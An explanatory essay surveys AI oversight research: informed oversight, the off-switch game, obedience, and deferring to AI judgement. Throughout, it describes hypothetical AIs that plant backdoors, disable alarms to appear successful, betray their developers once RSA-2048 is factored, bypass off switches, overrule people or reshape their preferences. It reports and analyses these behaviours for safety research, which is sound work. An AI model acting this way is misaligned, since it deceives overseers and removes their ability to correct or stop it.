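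Christiano suggested adding to the agent's reward a measure of how informative its explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objects that this goes wrong when a good explanation lowers the overseer's opinion of the action. In the backdoor example, suppose the agent earns a bonus for revealing a backdoor, and design B has none to reveal. Admitting to the backdoor cuts the score for design A from 9 to −90, so the agent will admit to it only for a bonus of more than 99. But with that bonus, design A earns more than 9, while design B earns 8. Any bonus large enough to make the agent admit to a backdoor therefore also rewards it for choosing a design that has one. The company could refuse to build the flawed design, but it would still have trained its agent to propose such designs.

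*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* accepts that the overseer will usually miss the flaw. The overseer needs only a method that sometimes catches forbidden actions and a penalty that grows as the chance of catching them shrinks. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that a less certain punishment must be more severe. If an inspection finds one backdoor in a thousand, a penalty of 10,000 lowers the average reward for a flawed design A from 9 to about −1. An agent that can work this out should choose design B even if it has never received the penalty.

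A critic of the proposal replied that reinforcement learning agents acquire their aims only through training, so the huge penalties would have to occur during training. An agent might collect hundreds of rewards for flawed designs before it received a single penalty. False alarms are also a problem. If the inspection wrongly condemns just one sound design in 10,000, the average reward for a sound design A falls from 9 to slightly below 8, and the agent does better with design B. Still, the critic granted that catching plagiarism one time in a thousand is somewhat easier than catching it nine times in ten.

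### Rewarding what she understands or what seems to work

In an online discussion of the argument, someone asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't just give a low score to any action whose rationale she didn't understand. Christiano replied that this would leave much of what the agent could do unused, as with the particle accelerator. Some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thought relying on such regularities may be an important part of how people act intelligently. More capable helpers might eventually let the overseer understand one of these actions, but he expected that by then the agent would be capable of others she could not understand.

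In the example, an overseer who can never rule out a backdoor in design A could choose design B every time, for a value of 8. A rival company that took the risk would average 9, as long as only one design in a hundred was flawed. On average, the cautious company would get one point less per decision than its rival, and almost two points less than it could if its overseer knew what its own agent knows.

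The overseer could instead reward actions that seem to have worked. In Christiano's example, an agent protects a computer network and earns a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack. The agent looks for actions that will lead the overseer to conclude that there was no attack. Disabling the alarms would do this and may be easier than keeping attackers out. Likewise, an agent whose job is to acquire resources could convince its owner that he has a lot of money when he has none. If the overseer infers that an action was good because it worked, the agent may know something about the action that she doesn't.

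The questioner pointed out that people run the same risk when they act for themselves. Someone with an unreliable detector might try several ways of securing a network, find one that stops the detector from working, and use it everywhere because the alarms have stopped. Christiano had said that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work, unless they get lucky or run a very powerful search, which he considered dangerous for the same reason. The questioner's example shows that ordinary people often lack this understanding too. But a person may try five options while training may try millions, and the more options an overseer's agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that fools her.

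Another suggestion was to train the agent to imitate the overseer's decisions instead of training it on scores for its own. Christiano agreed that an imitator would not need informed oversight to give it the right incentives. But developers would still need informed oversight to check whether training had produced a system with aims of its own. Christiano also did not see how imitation could compete with reinforcement learning unless reinforcement learning added nothing.

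An overseer who knows more than the agent is likely to cost more to run. Christiano thought this acceptable if the overseer scored only a small sample of the agent's actions. An overseer ten times as expensive as the agent would have to score fewer than a tenth of its actions. The questioner asked whether an agent can learn as well from so few scores, but the discussion did not settle this.

### Why more computation may not be enough

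In the schemes Christiano had in mind, the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The questioner asked how the agent could know something the overseer didn't. Another participant had compared the agent to a lobbyist misleading a politician, or a spy misleading a counterintelligence officer. But lobbyists and spies have information their targets lack, and more time to think about it. The participant agreed that the comparison was imperfect, and said he was worried mainly because nobody had explained why the outcome would be good.

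Christiano's more specific answer was that an agent can pick up complicated regularities as training adjusts its weights to fit an enormous amount of data. For example, an agent that has processed millions of code changes might have learned that backdoors tend to go with a certain odd way of naming variables. An overseer with ten times the computing power could study the same file for a week without thinking to look at the names. She could also examine the training data, which Christiano saw as a reason to think informed oversight might be possible. But he knew of no guarantee that an overseer who reasons in explicit steps would find everything the agent had learned in training.

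The questioner also wondered whether more training would solve the problem. If an agent pursues a harmful aim and chooses plans that look good to the overseer, a similar agent that cared a little more about looking good would earn slightly more reward, so training should gradually remove the harmful aim. The other participant accepted this in theory but said reinforcement learning does not reliably find the best possible agent. The backdoor example suggests a further difficulty. If sound and flawed versions of design A both earn 9, an agent that prefers backdoors earns as much as one that does not, so the rewards do not discourage the preference.

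### How much knowledge is enough

The derivation shows that an overseer whose beliefs dominate the agent's gives the right incentives, but not that she needs to know so much. She only has to rank the available actions correctly, and she can do that while knowing less than the agent about almost everything.

In the backdoor example, if the overseer gives the backdoor a probability p, she scores design A at 10 − 100p, so she prefers design B when p exceeds 2%. A sign of trouble that raised her estimate from 1% to 3% would be enough to change her choice, even if she didn't find the backdoor or understand how it works.

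The overseer cannot easily tell in advance which facts she can safely miss. Christiano notes that even an ordinary-looking gap in her understanding could hide an attack. For example, a sequence of bits sent across a network may look harmless even to someone who sees every bit. The overseer also cannot be equally suspicious of every design, because she would then reject the 99 sound ones along with the flawed one.

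When the questioner asked whether it would be enough to make sure that a model was not doing anything malign, Christiano said that the overseer must understand what facts the model knows, whether or not they relate to harm. He added that this is less than fully understanding what the model does. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing a good line by hand, but the result probably contains no knowledge that you lack.

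Full knowledge is therefore best seen as a standard that would be sufficient if an overseer could meet it. The examples give strong reason to think she needs to know more than she would by default, but they don't show that she needs to know everything the AI knows. Nobody in the discussion offered a precise standard in between.

### Harms that the agent does not foresee

If neither the overseer nor the agent knows about the backdoor, dominance does not prevent the loss. The overseer scores design A at 9, the agent chooses it, and the company loses 98 points relative to design B. Christiano only wanted the overseer to detect any trouble that the agent causes deliberately, since an agent cannot exploit her using knowledge it doesn't have.

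Harm that training favours but nobody plans is a less clear case. The questioner described an agent that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement while thinking about something unrelated. Suppose an AI's reviews become so long and tidy that tired engineers stop reading at the second page and approve them. Approval brings reward, so training strengthens the AI's habit of writing such reviews. The AI never thinks about deceiving anyone, so an overseer who knew all its thoughts would find no plan to do so.

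Another researcher replied that the overseer should inspect the history of the training as well as the finished agent. If training changes the agent gradually, she can look for the last version she could still oversee properly, correct the problem, and continue training from there. He expected training to remain gradual. The questioner was less sure, since people sometimes see where a series of small improvements is leading and jump straight to the end. The researcher also conceded that it was still "a very open question" what looking for attacks would involve.

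### An agent that behaves well until a signal appears

The derivation assumes that the agent will go on choosing whatever would have earned the higher reward. Christiano gives a deliberately silly example of how this can fail. RSA-2048 is a published number, the product of two very large primes. Suppose an agent has learned to behave well until it sees that someone has factored this number. If the developers cannot factor it, they cannot show the agent the real signal during training. The agent behaves well and earns high rewards throughout training, then betrays the developers years later when the factors appear in the news.

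An overseer who knows everything the agent knows might still miss this. The agent may plan nothing during training but still be disposed to act differently when it sees the factors, much as someone who has never been in a fire may not know that he would panic. Dominance covers what the agent knows now, which can hardly include what it will do in a situation it has never considered.

For this reason Christiano wanted a second safeguard, in which an adversary searches for situations where the agent would behave unacceptably, so that developers can train the agent to behave better in them. The adversary can't factor RSA-2048 either, so Christiano would let it present a description, such as "the agent sees that RSA-2048 has been factored", in place of the factors. The descriptions need limits, because no agent could pass the test if the adversary could specify a world in which the agent kills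 everyone. The adversary would also need a way to look inside the agent and find which descriptions to try. Christiano thought this safeguard also needed informed oversight, because someone has to recognise the bad behaviour the adversary finds.

### Whether safety can avoid the requirement

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued with Christiano about whether an aligned AI has to be as capable as its unaligned rivals. Christiano offered a reason unrelated to the market. He was concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only because this serves some other aim. He asked how to prevent it without depending on competitiveness, and the only obvious answer he could think of was not to use machine learning.

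Cohen replied that the overseer has to keep up with the agent, but the two need not keep up with anyone else's AI. A developer could build a modest agent and an overseer strong enough to supervise it. Christiano objected that the developer would then have to hold the agent back to stop it from overpowering the overseer, and that it was not clear how to do this stably. The only appealing solution he saw was to make the overseer competitive.

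Cohen also questioned whether an agent must be looking for a chance to betray its overseer. He proposed an AI that shows its operator messages and earns reward when they help the operator do better on randomly selected prediction tasks. The correct answer to each task is what would have happened if the operator had never seen the message. If the operator has to predict how many payments will fail next week, the AI gains nothing by causing failures to make a prediction come true, because the correct answer is the number that would have failed without the message.

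This proposal removes one motive for manipulation without requiring an overseer who knows what the AI knows. But someone still has to find out or estimate what would have happened without the message, which may be difficult when messages affect large decisions. And an AI that only gives people information is less useful than one that acts. Cohen mentioned several ideas for agents that do more, including measures that penalise large effects on the world, but thought such agents would be far harder to make safe. He said he would find them more appealing if he believed that a safe AI had to match its unsafe competitors.

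Cohen seems right that a company content with a weaker agent can make do with a weaker overseer. Christiano's objection is strongest when the company keeps improving its agent to match its rivals, because the overseer must then improve as fast as the agent. He called the competitive overseer the best approach he knew of at the time, but did not claim to have shown that all others must fail.

### How Google DeepMind uses the idea

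Google DeepMind adopted a version of informed oversight in its plan for making advanced AI safe. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say it would be sufficient for ruling out misalignment if people knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always endorsed those outputs correctly. Christiano's derivation is also a claim about what would be sufficient.

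They use "knew" broadly enough to cover an instinctive bias that the model has learned, and even a case where training has taught the model to believe that a harmful action is good. An overseer who meets their standard must therefore uncover things that the model could not report even if she asked.

Shah and colleagues use a separate category, mistakes, for harms that the AI did not know about. In their example, an AI that runs a power grid doesn't realise that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. They leave mistakes outside the scope of the plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, to work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. They also think mistakes are much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm. Their reasoning may be right for the power cut, but it is harder to apply to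 decisions whose effects take years to appear, because testing gives little warning of them.

Because full informed oversight is so ambitious, they aim for a more limited goal called amplified oversight. For a single input and the AI's output, the feedback should be as good as a person could give if she understood all the AI's reasons for the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. Their example is a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but a second AI could point to a possible flaw in a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether it was real.

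Even perfect feedback on every output in training would not correct the agent that waits to see RSA-2048 factored before it misbehaves. Shah and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They use amplified oversight to address flawed rewards, and rely on other methods for a model that pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. In case training fails, they also plan to use monitoring and restricted access to limit what a misaligned system could do.

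They leave open what part people should play in amplified oversight, and how far to let AIs imitate or take over human judgements as trust in them grows. They also require people to endorse outputs correctly, which takes more than knowledge. A person who had learned everything an AI knew about a ten-year plan could still choose badly. The definition avoids this problem by assuming unlimited reflection.

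## Who should decide when a person and an AI know different things

An overseer who scores an agent's actions may also want to stop an action before it does harm, but a capable agent might be able to prevent her. Even without an instinct for survival, an AI with almost any goal has some reason to stay switched on because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an AI would leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, this depends on how sure the AI is of what the person wants and how well that person decides.

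### The off-switch game

An AI is considering an action whose value to a person, U, could be positive or negative. It can bypass its off switch and act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also tell her what it proposes and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The AI wants only what is good for the person, but it is unsure of U, the value of the action to her. She knows U but cannot write her preferences down in a form the AI could follow. Waiting for her decision has no downside, the game is played once, and her decision is the only further evidence the AI will get. If she is rational, she stops the action exactly when U is negative.

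Under these assumptions the AI never does worse by waiting. If she lets it go ahead, the action was good and the AI does what it would have done anyway. If she stops it, the action was bad, and the AI did not want to do anything bad for her. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The AI would give up the action's possible benefit by switching itself off, and would risk the action's possible harm by acting at once. Both amounts are above zero whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

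Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, takes an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking yields 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

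The AI can gain by waiting for her decision only if that decision depends on U. If the switch were triggered at random, the AI would learn nothing from being switched off, and waiting would never be better than the best of its other options.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability p. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the AI waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake:

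0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

Waiting is better than acting only if p, the person's chance of being wrong, is below 0.4. If the AI studies the matter further and becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10p, so waiting is better only if p is below 0.05. A person who is wrong one time in ten was well worth asking before, but the AI now does better without her, even though her judgement is as good as it was.

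When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the AI defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it would be alone. Total trust similarly requires a person to expect better decisions from an expert than from herself. So as an AI's knowledge outgrows a person's, under this model it has less and less reason to defer to her.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a formula for the value of waiting for a person's decision, given any beliefs and any error rates. The formula implies that an AI should act without asking when it expects to lose more from the person blocking good actions than it would save from the person blocking bad ones. A large possible loss therefore favours asking. For example, if the AI is 99.5% sure that an action is good, and a good outcome would gain 10 while a bad one would lose 1,000, acting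 yields 4.95 on average and waiting yields 9.95 − 14.95p, where p is the person's error rate. The AI should then consult anyone who errs less than about a third of the time. If the bad outcome would lose only 10, it should consult only someone who errs less than once in 200 decisions. But this protects people only if the AI knows how bad the bad outcome would be.

A penalty for asking has the opposite effect. If asking subtracts 1 from the payoff and the person never errs, the AI that is 60% sure still asks, because asking yields 5 on average and acting without asking yields 2. The AI that is 95% sure does not ask, because asking yields 8.5 and acting yields 9. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) lists three assumptions the original result depends on: feedback carries no penalty, the game has a single round, and the human is rational. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement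 learning, is the wider framework for the game, in which an AI tries to satisfy preferences it has to learn. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not think an AI should always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They also warned against keeping an AI deferential by making it as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it then could not pick out actions worth proposing. In their simulations, the loss from this uncertainty grew with the number of actions the AI had to choose from.

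### Listening without obeying

The threshold can be much lower than in the example above. In Neth's example, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and its possible values are spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5 if her answers are always right. Once more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better by not asking. The threshold is this low because a mistaken "no" loses 45 on average, compared with only 5 for a mistaken "yes". An answer can mislead because Rob mishears it, or because Alice lies, perhaps to herself.

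At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, since Rob would book regardless of what she said. An AI can therefore value information about what people want and still ignore what they tell it. Neth notes that some agents might avoid the information altogether, because an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to see evidence that could mislead it.

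The off-switch game appealed to researchers partly because it didn't require anyone to specify human preferences correctly in advance. Neth argues that the problem returns when people's answers can be misleading, because the AI's behaviour then depends on the beliefs it starts with. An AI with reasonable starting beliefs may be right to overrule a slip of the tongue, but one with strange beliefs may treat every objection as a slip. Neth applies this to Russell's example of an AI whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI were confident enough in the plan, it might carry it out without asking.

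Developers could try to build an AI that assumes people never mislead it. Neth doubts that anyone would use one for important work, because it would be bad at any task that requires understanding people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

### An AI with the wrong idea of what people want

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares an AI that obeys every order in a series with one that may disobey. The person giving the orders knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The second AI uses her orders to estimate how much she cares about each of several features, such as speed and price, and then takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

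If the AI's model of the person is right, the best possible estimator never does worse on average than the obedient AI, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows her orders only when they are the ones she should have given.

An AI can mistake a sound order for an error if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an AI compares three software libraries on speed and price alone. The first scores −1 on both, the second 0 and the third +1. An engineer tells the AI to use the second because it is the only one with a licence the company can use. However the AI weights speed and price, the second library never comes out strictly ahead of both the others, so the AI can explain her order only as a mistake. In simulations, AIs whose models were missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than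 an AI that always obeyed.

Extra, irrelevant features were much less harmful. They made the AI more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a blindly obedient AI. Milli and colleagues therefore advise developers to give an AI too many features if they are unsure how many it needs.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for an AI to detect that its model is too simple. The AI obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, works out whether it would have obeyed had that been the only order it had ever received. If its model is right, and it estimates preferences from the orders alone, without other beliefs about what people tend to want, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the model is probably missing something and the AI should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the performance of an AI with missing features and did not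 make it worse when no features were missing. However, the check depends on how the AI estimates preferences, and Milli and colleagues did not know of a similar one for the theoretically best estimator.

Milli et al. (2017), in *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, draws a stricter lesson from similar cases, in which programmers' mistakes about the reward function remove an AI's reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey would rather have obedience depend on something easier to get right than the AI's entire model of human preferences, such as one small module that people have verified.

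### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in their Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, where the person and the AI each see part of the situation. The AI then acts, switches itself off, or waits for the person to decide. Both are rational and want the same outcome, and each knows how the other will behave.

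In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works properly on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

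If the AI always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, approving has an expected payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for her approval only when the code is modern. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues report that no other plan does as well. So the AI has a reason to bypass the switch even though they have the same goals and she makes no mistakes. She would have stopped it from running legacy code on version 2.0 if she had known the code was legacy.

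Suppose the AI could tell her which code it has. She would run it in the two cases where it matches her system and refuse in the others, for an average of 2. The average would be the same if she instead told the AI her version and let it decide. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a party who knows everything relevant that the other knows can decide alone without any loss, even if neither knows the whole situation.

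The result supports informed oversight for a reason unrelated to rewards. An overseer who knows everything the AI knows can keep the final say without making outcomes worse. But the result supports the AI's independence just as strongly, because an AI that knows everything its overseer knows gains nothing by asking her. Neither condition holds in a company whose engineers remember the month-end invoices and whose AI has found the reused secret key. Unless the engineers and the AI can tell each other enough, letting either make every decision may lead to worse outcomes.

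The more recent *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also models a person and an AI who each have private knowledge. Only the person knows her preferences, and only the AI knows how good its proposal is. The AI chooses whether to defer, and the person chooses whether to override it.

### Why better information can reduce deference

It would be natural to expect an AI to defer more to a person who knows more. Garber and colleagues show that it may defer less. In a variant of the file example, three versions of the operating system are equally likely, and so are two kinds of code:

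| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

At first she can see only the first digit of her version number. The best plan is for the AI always to wait and for her to approve only on version 2.0, which averages 1. Once she learns to read the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run code A without asking and to wait with code B, which she refuses only on version 1.0. The average rises to 4/3. Her new knowledge lets them avoid the −5 and run the code in every other case, but only if she can infer from a request that the code is B.

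Communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which making one more message available to the AI changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Extra information and messages never make the best plan worse in these games, so the average payoff can rise even as the AI defers less. They leave open how often anything like this would happen outside their examples.

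The best plans also require the person to work out what a request means. If she ignores its meaning and decides only from what she can see, giving her more information can make the result worse. An AI that could choose what she sees might then have a reason to keep her less informed, even though it wants what she wants.

### Goals the AI does not share

All of these results assume that the AI is trying to give people what they want. The result in *The Off-Switch Game* does not protect people from an AI that is uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI whose makers believe it is serving human preferences, when it actually plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. This AI would have some reason to ask people about the colour, but no reason to let them stop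 it from making paperclips.

Even a well-meaning AI might defer only for a while. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the AI can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the off switch, learn what she wants, and then decide for itself. That may do little harm if it learns the right answer, but people want an off switch largely in case it learns the wrong one, and by then it may be confident enough to ignore them.

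The AI may also be able to change what the person wants. Neth sets this aside but notes that Rob might have a reason to make Alice's preferences easier to satisfy. Rob could then ask permission every time and always get it, and the off switch would not protect Alice because she would no longer want to press it.

### Control for its own sake

In the file example, the person gets 0.75 more on average if the AI sometimes acts without asking, but she may still prefer to be asked. Garber and colleagues note that the payoffs might not include everything she cares about, and that an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise them may then be a cause for concern. If having the final say were worth more than 0.75 to her, she would be better off with an AI that always waits.

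Developers could add such a value to the AI's payoff, but they would have to get the amount right. If they set it at 1, the AI would still bypass her whenever it expected to gain more than 1 by doing so. People who want control to protect against errors in the AI's estimates would lose it in just the cases where the AI overestimated the gain.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi avoids this trade by ranking the AI's aims: deference first, then keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and finally doing the task. The higher aims are weighted so heavily that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such an AI is corrigible in the partially observable game, and as *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out, the proof does not need the AI to be uncertain about what people want.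 Confidence about what people want therefore gives the AI no reason to stop deferring.

In the file example, an AI that always defers gets a payoff of 1 instead of 1.75 if it can't tell the person which code it has. If it can and does truthfully tell her, they can get 2. Always deferring therefore lowers the payoff more when the person learns less of what the AI knows. When she learns little, she keeps control but makes some bad decisions, refusing legacy code that would have worked on version 1.0 and approving it on version 2.0, where it fails.

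In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms goes further and proposes training an AI whose only goal is corrigibility. It would obey the people in charge, act in careful, low-impact ways, and report anything that might be going wrong. Harms thinks combining corrigibility with another goal, such as curing cancer, is fragile because the other goal gives the AI reasons to resist correction. Both proposals describe the goals an AI should have, but developers would still need a way to train an AI to have those goals and to check that they had succeeded.

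## Why an AI trusted with decisions is said to need expert human judgement

An AI that always lets people switch it off can still give them bad advice. If the company's engineers ask it about the ten-year design, it may have no hidden aims, tell them everything it thinks, and still recommend the wrong choice. Nobody would see a reason to switch it off until the company had spent most of the money.

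Redwood Research raises the same problem in AI safety work. Besides the competitive pressure to defer to AIs, it expects that people will eventually be unable to contain a highly capable AI that turns against them. Under what it calls full deference, AIs would do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with threats such as a rival's dangerous AI, and decide on strategy. People could also defer in part, for example by letting AIs choose research projects while people decide when to build a more powerful model. Redwood thinks that deferring in a rush poses huge risks, and favours it only for developers who cannot get more time.

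Its essay mostly sets aside scheming, in which an AI fakes good behaviour to pursue aims of its own, and considers what could go wrong with an AI that isn't scheming. Such an AI could make hasty commitments on people's behalf or give poor advice about how to use resources over the long run. It could also build a more powerful successor before it knows how to align one, which would bring back the problem of scheming by handing control to an AI with aims of its own.

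If AI developers stay on their current course and defer to AIs of fairly modest ability, Redwood thinks somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from scheming. For a careful developer with months to spare, it thinks most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. Neither estimate is based on measurement, but together they suggest that poor judgement is more of a danger when developers are careless or hurried.

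### Why the standard is a human expert

Redwood proposes that an AI should match top human experts in safety research. To do so, it would have to think of important considerations, choose well when evidence is thin, and do alignment research and philosophy. It would also have to put about as much effort into the work as people do. Its motives should make the outcome as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers had done the work.

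AIs are compared with people because people would otherwise do the work. Redwood sees no use in deferring to AIs unless they improve on people's combination of speed and safety. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* uses a similar test, under which a developer should defer to an AI if its training leads it to better conclusions than people would otherwise reach.

This standard can be lower than it sounds. An expert with ten years to think might choose far better than an AI, but a developer whose rival will release a dangerous system in three months can't wait that long. The AI then only has to beat what people could work out in three months. A shortage of time therefore makes it easier to justify deferring to the AI, even though the AI is no better.

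In another respect, the bar is higher than for any human expert. Redwood imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI working together for months, each at perhaps fifty times human speed, so that four months amounts to nearly seventeen years of work. The copies might talk each other into a delusion, or form an echo chamber in which new evidence no longer changes their views. A developer therefore needs the AIs' judgement to stay sound as they reflect and learn more about their situation. Redwood guesses that safely matching experts for about a month is harder than extending this to a decade.

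### The Basin of Good Deference

The first AIs would not need perfect judgement if they could improve the judgement of their successors. Redwood calls this hope the Basin of Good Deference. An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so, and to avoid a catastrophe in the meantime. The idea extends an older one, the basin of corrigibility, in which an AI that accepts correction helps people make it accept correction more reliably. An AI may want to improve its successor's judgement without knowing how, so willingness alone does not put it in the Basin of Good Deference.

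Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AIs has a 2% chance of getting the handover to the next one disastrously wrong. The chance that fifty handovers in a row go well is about 36%. If each generation instead halves the risk of the following handover, the risks are 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, which add up to less than 4% however many generations follow. An AI in the basin would produce something like the second pattern. With an AI just outside it, each generation might be more capable than the last but no wiser, and the risk could grow.

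It may be hard to get into the basin. To improve its own judgement safely, an AI must judge which changes are improvements, and it may not yet have the judgement to do so. Redwood therefore proposes that people decide how to improve the AIs until the AIs can do this better than people can. People could fill other gaps too. For example, if AIs were safe to rely on for everything except strategy, people could keep choosing the strategy for a while and accept the delay.

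Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but is unsure how it works or how easily an AI could end up in it. If there is no basin, people could still defer to AIs on other tasks, but not on making further deference safe. Redwood thinks the more plausible worry is that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

### The cost of staying in the basin

Even inside the basin, AIs would have to divide their effort between becoming more capable and keeping their alignment and judgement good enough for their new abilities. Redwood calls the ratio of the second effort to the first the deference-goodness tax. The tax could be close to zero if developers find methods that keep working as AIs improve. It could also be far above 100%, with ten times as much effort going into alignment and judgement as into capability.

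Suppose AIs could reach the next level of capability in four months if they did nothing else, and that the time needed is proportional to the effort. If a tax adds 25% to the effort, they need five months. If it adds 100%, they need eight, and if it adds 1,000%, they need forty-four. A rival without the tax still needs only four months, so the careful project needs a head start of one month in the first case and more than three years in the last, unless it can slow the rival down.

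Redwood gives several reasons why the tax might be manageable. The AIs could buy time, for example by coordinating with other countries or advocating new policies. They could share their methods with other developers, who would then behave more sensibly. Redwood also expects extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, to help work on judgement more than work on capability, so the tax should fall as AI labour becomes plentiful. Given a good start, it puts the chance that the AIs would manage the risks with about a month's lead at over 90%, though it follows the figure with a question mark. The estimate gives little indication of how likely a good start is.

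More capable AIs could do all this faster, but Redwood would still rather begin with AIs no more capable than top human experts. More capable AIs are more likely to scheme, and even expert-level AIs might run more than 30 times faster than people. The extra speed would also save little time. Suppose the remaining work would take people 20 months. AIs working at 20 times human speed would finish it in one month, and AIs working at 500 times human speed in little more than a day. But if people first need three months to make deference safe, the faster AIs would shorten the whole process only from four months to just over three.

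### Experts who disagree

Human experts disagree about the questions the AIs would have to settle. For example, some safety researchers help AI companies build powerful systems, while others try to hinder those companies. At least some of these researchers must be badly wrong about strategy, so expert judgement doesn't guarantee a good answer.

Redwood still guesses that expert human judgement would be enough. It names four prominent people in AI safety who disagree a great deal, Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, and thinks that AIs that reasoned about as well as any of them would probably be good enough. New evidence could resolve many of their disagreements, and there would be enough AI labour to pursue several strategies at once. In Redwood's view, errors of this kind might make the work five times slower without making it much more dangerous. It adds that people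 would have the same disagreements if they did the work themselves. The objection is therefore a reason against deference only when the alternative is a plan that does not depend on today's researchers, such as a long pause to find ways to enhance human intelligence.

This reply is convincing for mistakes that people or AIs can undo. If the AIs spend a month on a useless research method, they lose a month. But if they wrongly conclude that a much more powerful model is safe to train, they may not get a second attempt, and pursuing other strategies in parallel will not help. Developers could tell the AIs to be very cautious before taking such steps, and Redwood thinks some caution might prevent most of the damage. But it grants that caution does not help if an AI's judgement is bad enough, because the AI may not recognise which steps require caution.

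Redwood also suggests combining several ways of reasoning, so that the AIs do not depend on one expert's outlook. A commenter in the essay's comment thread replied that experts themselves seem to reject this idea, since each acts on their own views rather than a mixture of everyone's. If experts are biased against combining views, the commenter asked, wouldn't a combination of experts have the same bias? The author answered that the guess already allowed for such biases, but agreed that companies might prefer their own ways of reasoning to a mixture.

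The commenter's point about bias is correct but incomplete. Averaging experts' estimates helps when they err in different directions. If one puts a risk at 10% and another at 50% when the right figure is 30%, their average is right. But if both say 10% because they learned from the same teachers, averaging doesn't correct the error.

AIs do offer one way to look for such shared errors. Few people who favour a particular style of reasoning have left a long record of predictions, so it is hard to tell how well the style works. Researchers could in principle build an AI that reasons in that style, give it only what people knew at some past date, and compare its predictions with what happened. Redwood hopes that styles that do well in these tests would also do well on questions about AI risk, but it may be hard to find test questions that are similar enough.

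### Whether expert learning brings superhuman ability

Human experts learn a lot from a few examples. A senior engineer may have lived through ten serious outages and learned something from each that she can apply to a new design. AI learns less from each example, and training has so far made up for this with far more data. This works poorly for questions with very little data, such as how to manage the arrival of powerful AI.

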